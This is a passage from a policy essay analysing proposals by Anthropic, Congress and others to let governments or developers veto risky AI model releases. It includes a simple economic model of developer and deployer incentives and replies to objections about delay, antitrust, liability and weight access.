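- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
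- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that a model, "as deployed", poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic lists several ways to prevent abuse of this power. For example, the agency might have to sue for every remedy, or an emergency order might lapse unless a court upheld it.

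This list is useful mainly because the agency can act on the first three grounds without proving that a disaster is coming. For example, if a developer gives its evaluator two days with a new model, the agency can object that two days is too short.

The draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, is much narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a block would require a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a block, and a federal judge in Washington would decide. No other agency could suspend a model, so the draft would apparently rule out a repeat of the June shutdown by other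 officials.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

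Calvin's objection is fair, although a judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since it would be the reason for the petition. The word "imminent" looks like a bigger obstacle. A model that helps people design pathogens could be dangerous for months before anyone used it that way, so Commerce would struggle to show that an attack was close. The judge would also owe Commerce's experts no deference and would have to choose between them and the developer's experts, who know the model better.

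The draft also has no licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks, the problem Anthropic's own framework had warned about.

Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft turned the framework's ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that circulating a bill shows what a company is asking for.

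*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a broader power, under which the government could block a model's release, training or internal use by its developer if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Government agencies or licensed third parties would have to test frontier models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Decisions to block would go through "a well-defined administrative process".

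"Unacceptable" is an easier test to meet than "imminent", but leaves more to officials' judgment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power. He doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather the government made them than the companies.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would also let the government stop risky models. Senate negotiators want a similar power, along with a duty of care for AI firms, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

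### Whose release the proposals cover

Anthropic's framework puts nearly all its duties on the firm that trains the model. If Microsoft connected an approved OpenAI model to every customer's email, the framework would not require a new review of the product.

The framework requires a second firm to keep a model secure only if the firm gets privileged or early access to it in a way that someone could misuse. A company in Microsoft's position in 2022 would have had to protect the early model from theft, but it could still have tried the model on Bing users.

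The evaluator would get access to the developer's models, reports and answers, but not to the deployer's system prompt or filters, even though the framework's phrase "as deployed" might seem to include the deployer's product. The evaluator could easily approve a model that was safe in the developer's own app and miss how it behaved in a deployer's toy.

The draft bill may reach further, because a court could block a model's use as well as its release. But American court orders normally bind only the parties to the case and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey. A deployer with its own copy and its own contract might not fall into either group, so Commerce would want to name it in the petition, if the final law allowed that. Amodei's November principles are also about frontier AI companies, though "commercial model releases" could be read to include releases by a deployer.

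Agreements between the developer and the firm shipping its model would have to cover most disputes over release. The risk-management profile for foundation models is a start, because it divides the work between the two firms according to what each is competent to do. A veto in the licence or a joint board would add a rule for cases where the firms interpret the results of that work differently.

### A simple model of who should hold the veto

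Suppose that shipping a product earns two firms B and causes expected harm L, both in millions of dollars. The developer gets a share r of the earnings and bears a share d of the harm, and the deployer gets and bears the rest. Each firm agrees to ship if it expects to come out ahead:

Developer: rB > dL

Deployer: (1 − r)B > (1 − d)L

Let B = 10, r = 0.2 and d = 0.5. The developer earns 2 and bears half the harm, so it agrees only if L is below 4. The deployer earns 8 and agrees if L is below 16. Shipping is worthwhile for the two firms together if L is below 10.

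| Harm (L) | Developer's net gain | Deployer's net gain | Total | Without a veto | With a developer's veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.5 | +6.5 | +7 | Ships | Ships |
| 8 | −2 | +4 | +2 | Ships | Stopped |
| 12 | −4 | +2 | −2 | Ships | Stopped |
| 18 | −7 | −1 | −8 | Deployer decides not to ship | Stopped |

The developer's veto stops the harmful release at L = 12, but also the worthwhile one at L = 8. If every value of L from 0 to 20 were equally likely, the veto would do as much damage as it prevented, an average of 0.9 per proposed release. It would stop the deployer from shipping harmful products when L is between 10 and 16, but it would also block worthwhile ones when L is between 4 and 10. A developer's veto therefore makes more sense for an agent that can hack into networks, where L is more likely to be high, than for an app that summarises meetings.

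A joint board would give the same results as the developer's veto in this example, because the developer is always the more reluctant firm.

When r = d, both firms ask only whether B exceeds L, so they agree about every release. They can move towards r = d by changing the price. If the developer took half the earnings, both firms would ship at L = 8 and refuse at L = 12.

They can also bargain over a single release. At L = 8, the deployer could pay the developer 3 for its consent, and each would end up 1 better off. At L = 12, the deployer gains only 2, which can't cover the developer's loss of 4, so the developer would still block the release. Microsoft and OpenAI could negotiate like this over one product, but a toymaker that accepted standard terms online probably couldn't.

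An indemnity can make the developer's veto useless. If the deployer promises to cover all the developer's losses and can afford to, the developer has no financial reason to veto any release, however harmful.

Uncompensated harm to outsiders changes the result most. Suppose the firms pay for only a quarter of the harm and still split that quarter equally. The developer agrees to ship at any L below 16, and the deployer at any L below 64. Both would ship at L = 12, even though the harm exceeds the earnings. Setting r = d no longer helps much, because the firms would then agree to every release with L below 40.

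When outsiders bear some of the losses from a release, the firms' agreement is no evidence that the release is worthwhile. Either someone who counts those losses has to hold the veto, or the law has to make the firms pay for more of them. Amodei's November outline would do some of both. It would keep existing liability law and divide responsibility according to fault (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

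The model leaves out the benefits to users, who may get far more from a product than the firms earn. It also assumes that both firms know L, though in practice they would argue about L most.

### Objections and replies

Microsoft began adding Fable 5.2 to its office assistant two days after Anthropic listed the model. A review of ten working days would have delayed that rollout by about two weeks.

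The harm from waiting depends on what people can use in the meantime. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) modelled a different wait, one that Amodei wants developers to observe before they use a new model for their own AI research. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because research would continue with the best model already in use. A deployer can likewise keep selling the previous model during a two-week wait, so most customers would lose little.

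Delaying a security fix is much worse than delaying other releases. A contract should let either firm restrict or withdraw a dangerous model at once and argue about it afterwards.

A developer could use a veto against competitors. When Anthropic cut Windsurf's capacity over its reported sale to OpenAI, a right to veto unsafe products would have let it cite safety as a more respectable reason. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a related worry about Amodei's plans for the whole industry, because Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

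According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told critics that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms below a revenue threshold. This partly addresses the concern about start-ups, but not the one about a rival of Anthropic's size.

Anthropic's framework has a better safeguard, which requires the agency to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards. A licence could include a similar rule. A developer that vetoed a customer's product would have to give written reasons, and could not sell a similar product until that product overcame the same objection. Anthropic, for example, could block a customer's dangerous coding tool, but would have to hold its own coding tool to the same test.

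American antitrust law is usually more lenient towards limits that a supplier places on a customer than towards agreements between competitors. Many developers compete with the deployers they supply. Microsoft trains its own models, so if a joint board with OpenAI delayed a Microsoft product, the delay might look like an agreement between competitors to hold back a launch.

The firms could reduce that risk, but not eliminate it, by limiting the board to safety evidence, barring discussion of prices and sales plans, and letting an outside expert settle disputes. A government veto carries less of this risk, because a firm that obeys an order has not made an agreement with its competitor.

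If two firms have to approve a release, each may rely on the other to find the problems. The contract can reduce this risk by listing which firm runs which tests and stating that one firm's approval does not relieve the other of responsibility. Similarly, under Anthropic's framework, complying with regulation would not by itself give a firm immunity.

A developer may not want a veto, because taking part in a product's design can make the developer easier to sue. A legislature could provide that a safety review alone does not count as taking part in the design, but then the developer might face no consequences for a careless review. A better rule would protect only reviews that meet a published standard.

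**Weights already handed over.** A developer that has given a deployer ordinary access to the weights can refuse consent, but the deployer can still run the model. The developer has to build in the veto before the handover. For example, it could encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved machines with a key that the developer renews every week. If the developer stopped renewing the key, the product would stop working within a week, unless someone had extracted an unencrypted copy.

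A large deployer might well reject those terms, because a dispute over money could then shut down its product. Microsoft negotiated for years to be able to continue without OpenAI. One compromise would be to give the renewal key to an independent expert, who could withhold it only for the safety reasons listed in the contract.

Only a veto before publication can reach every copy of an open-weight model. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).
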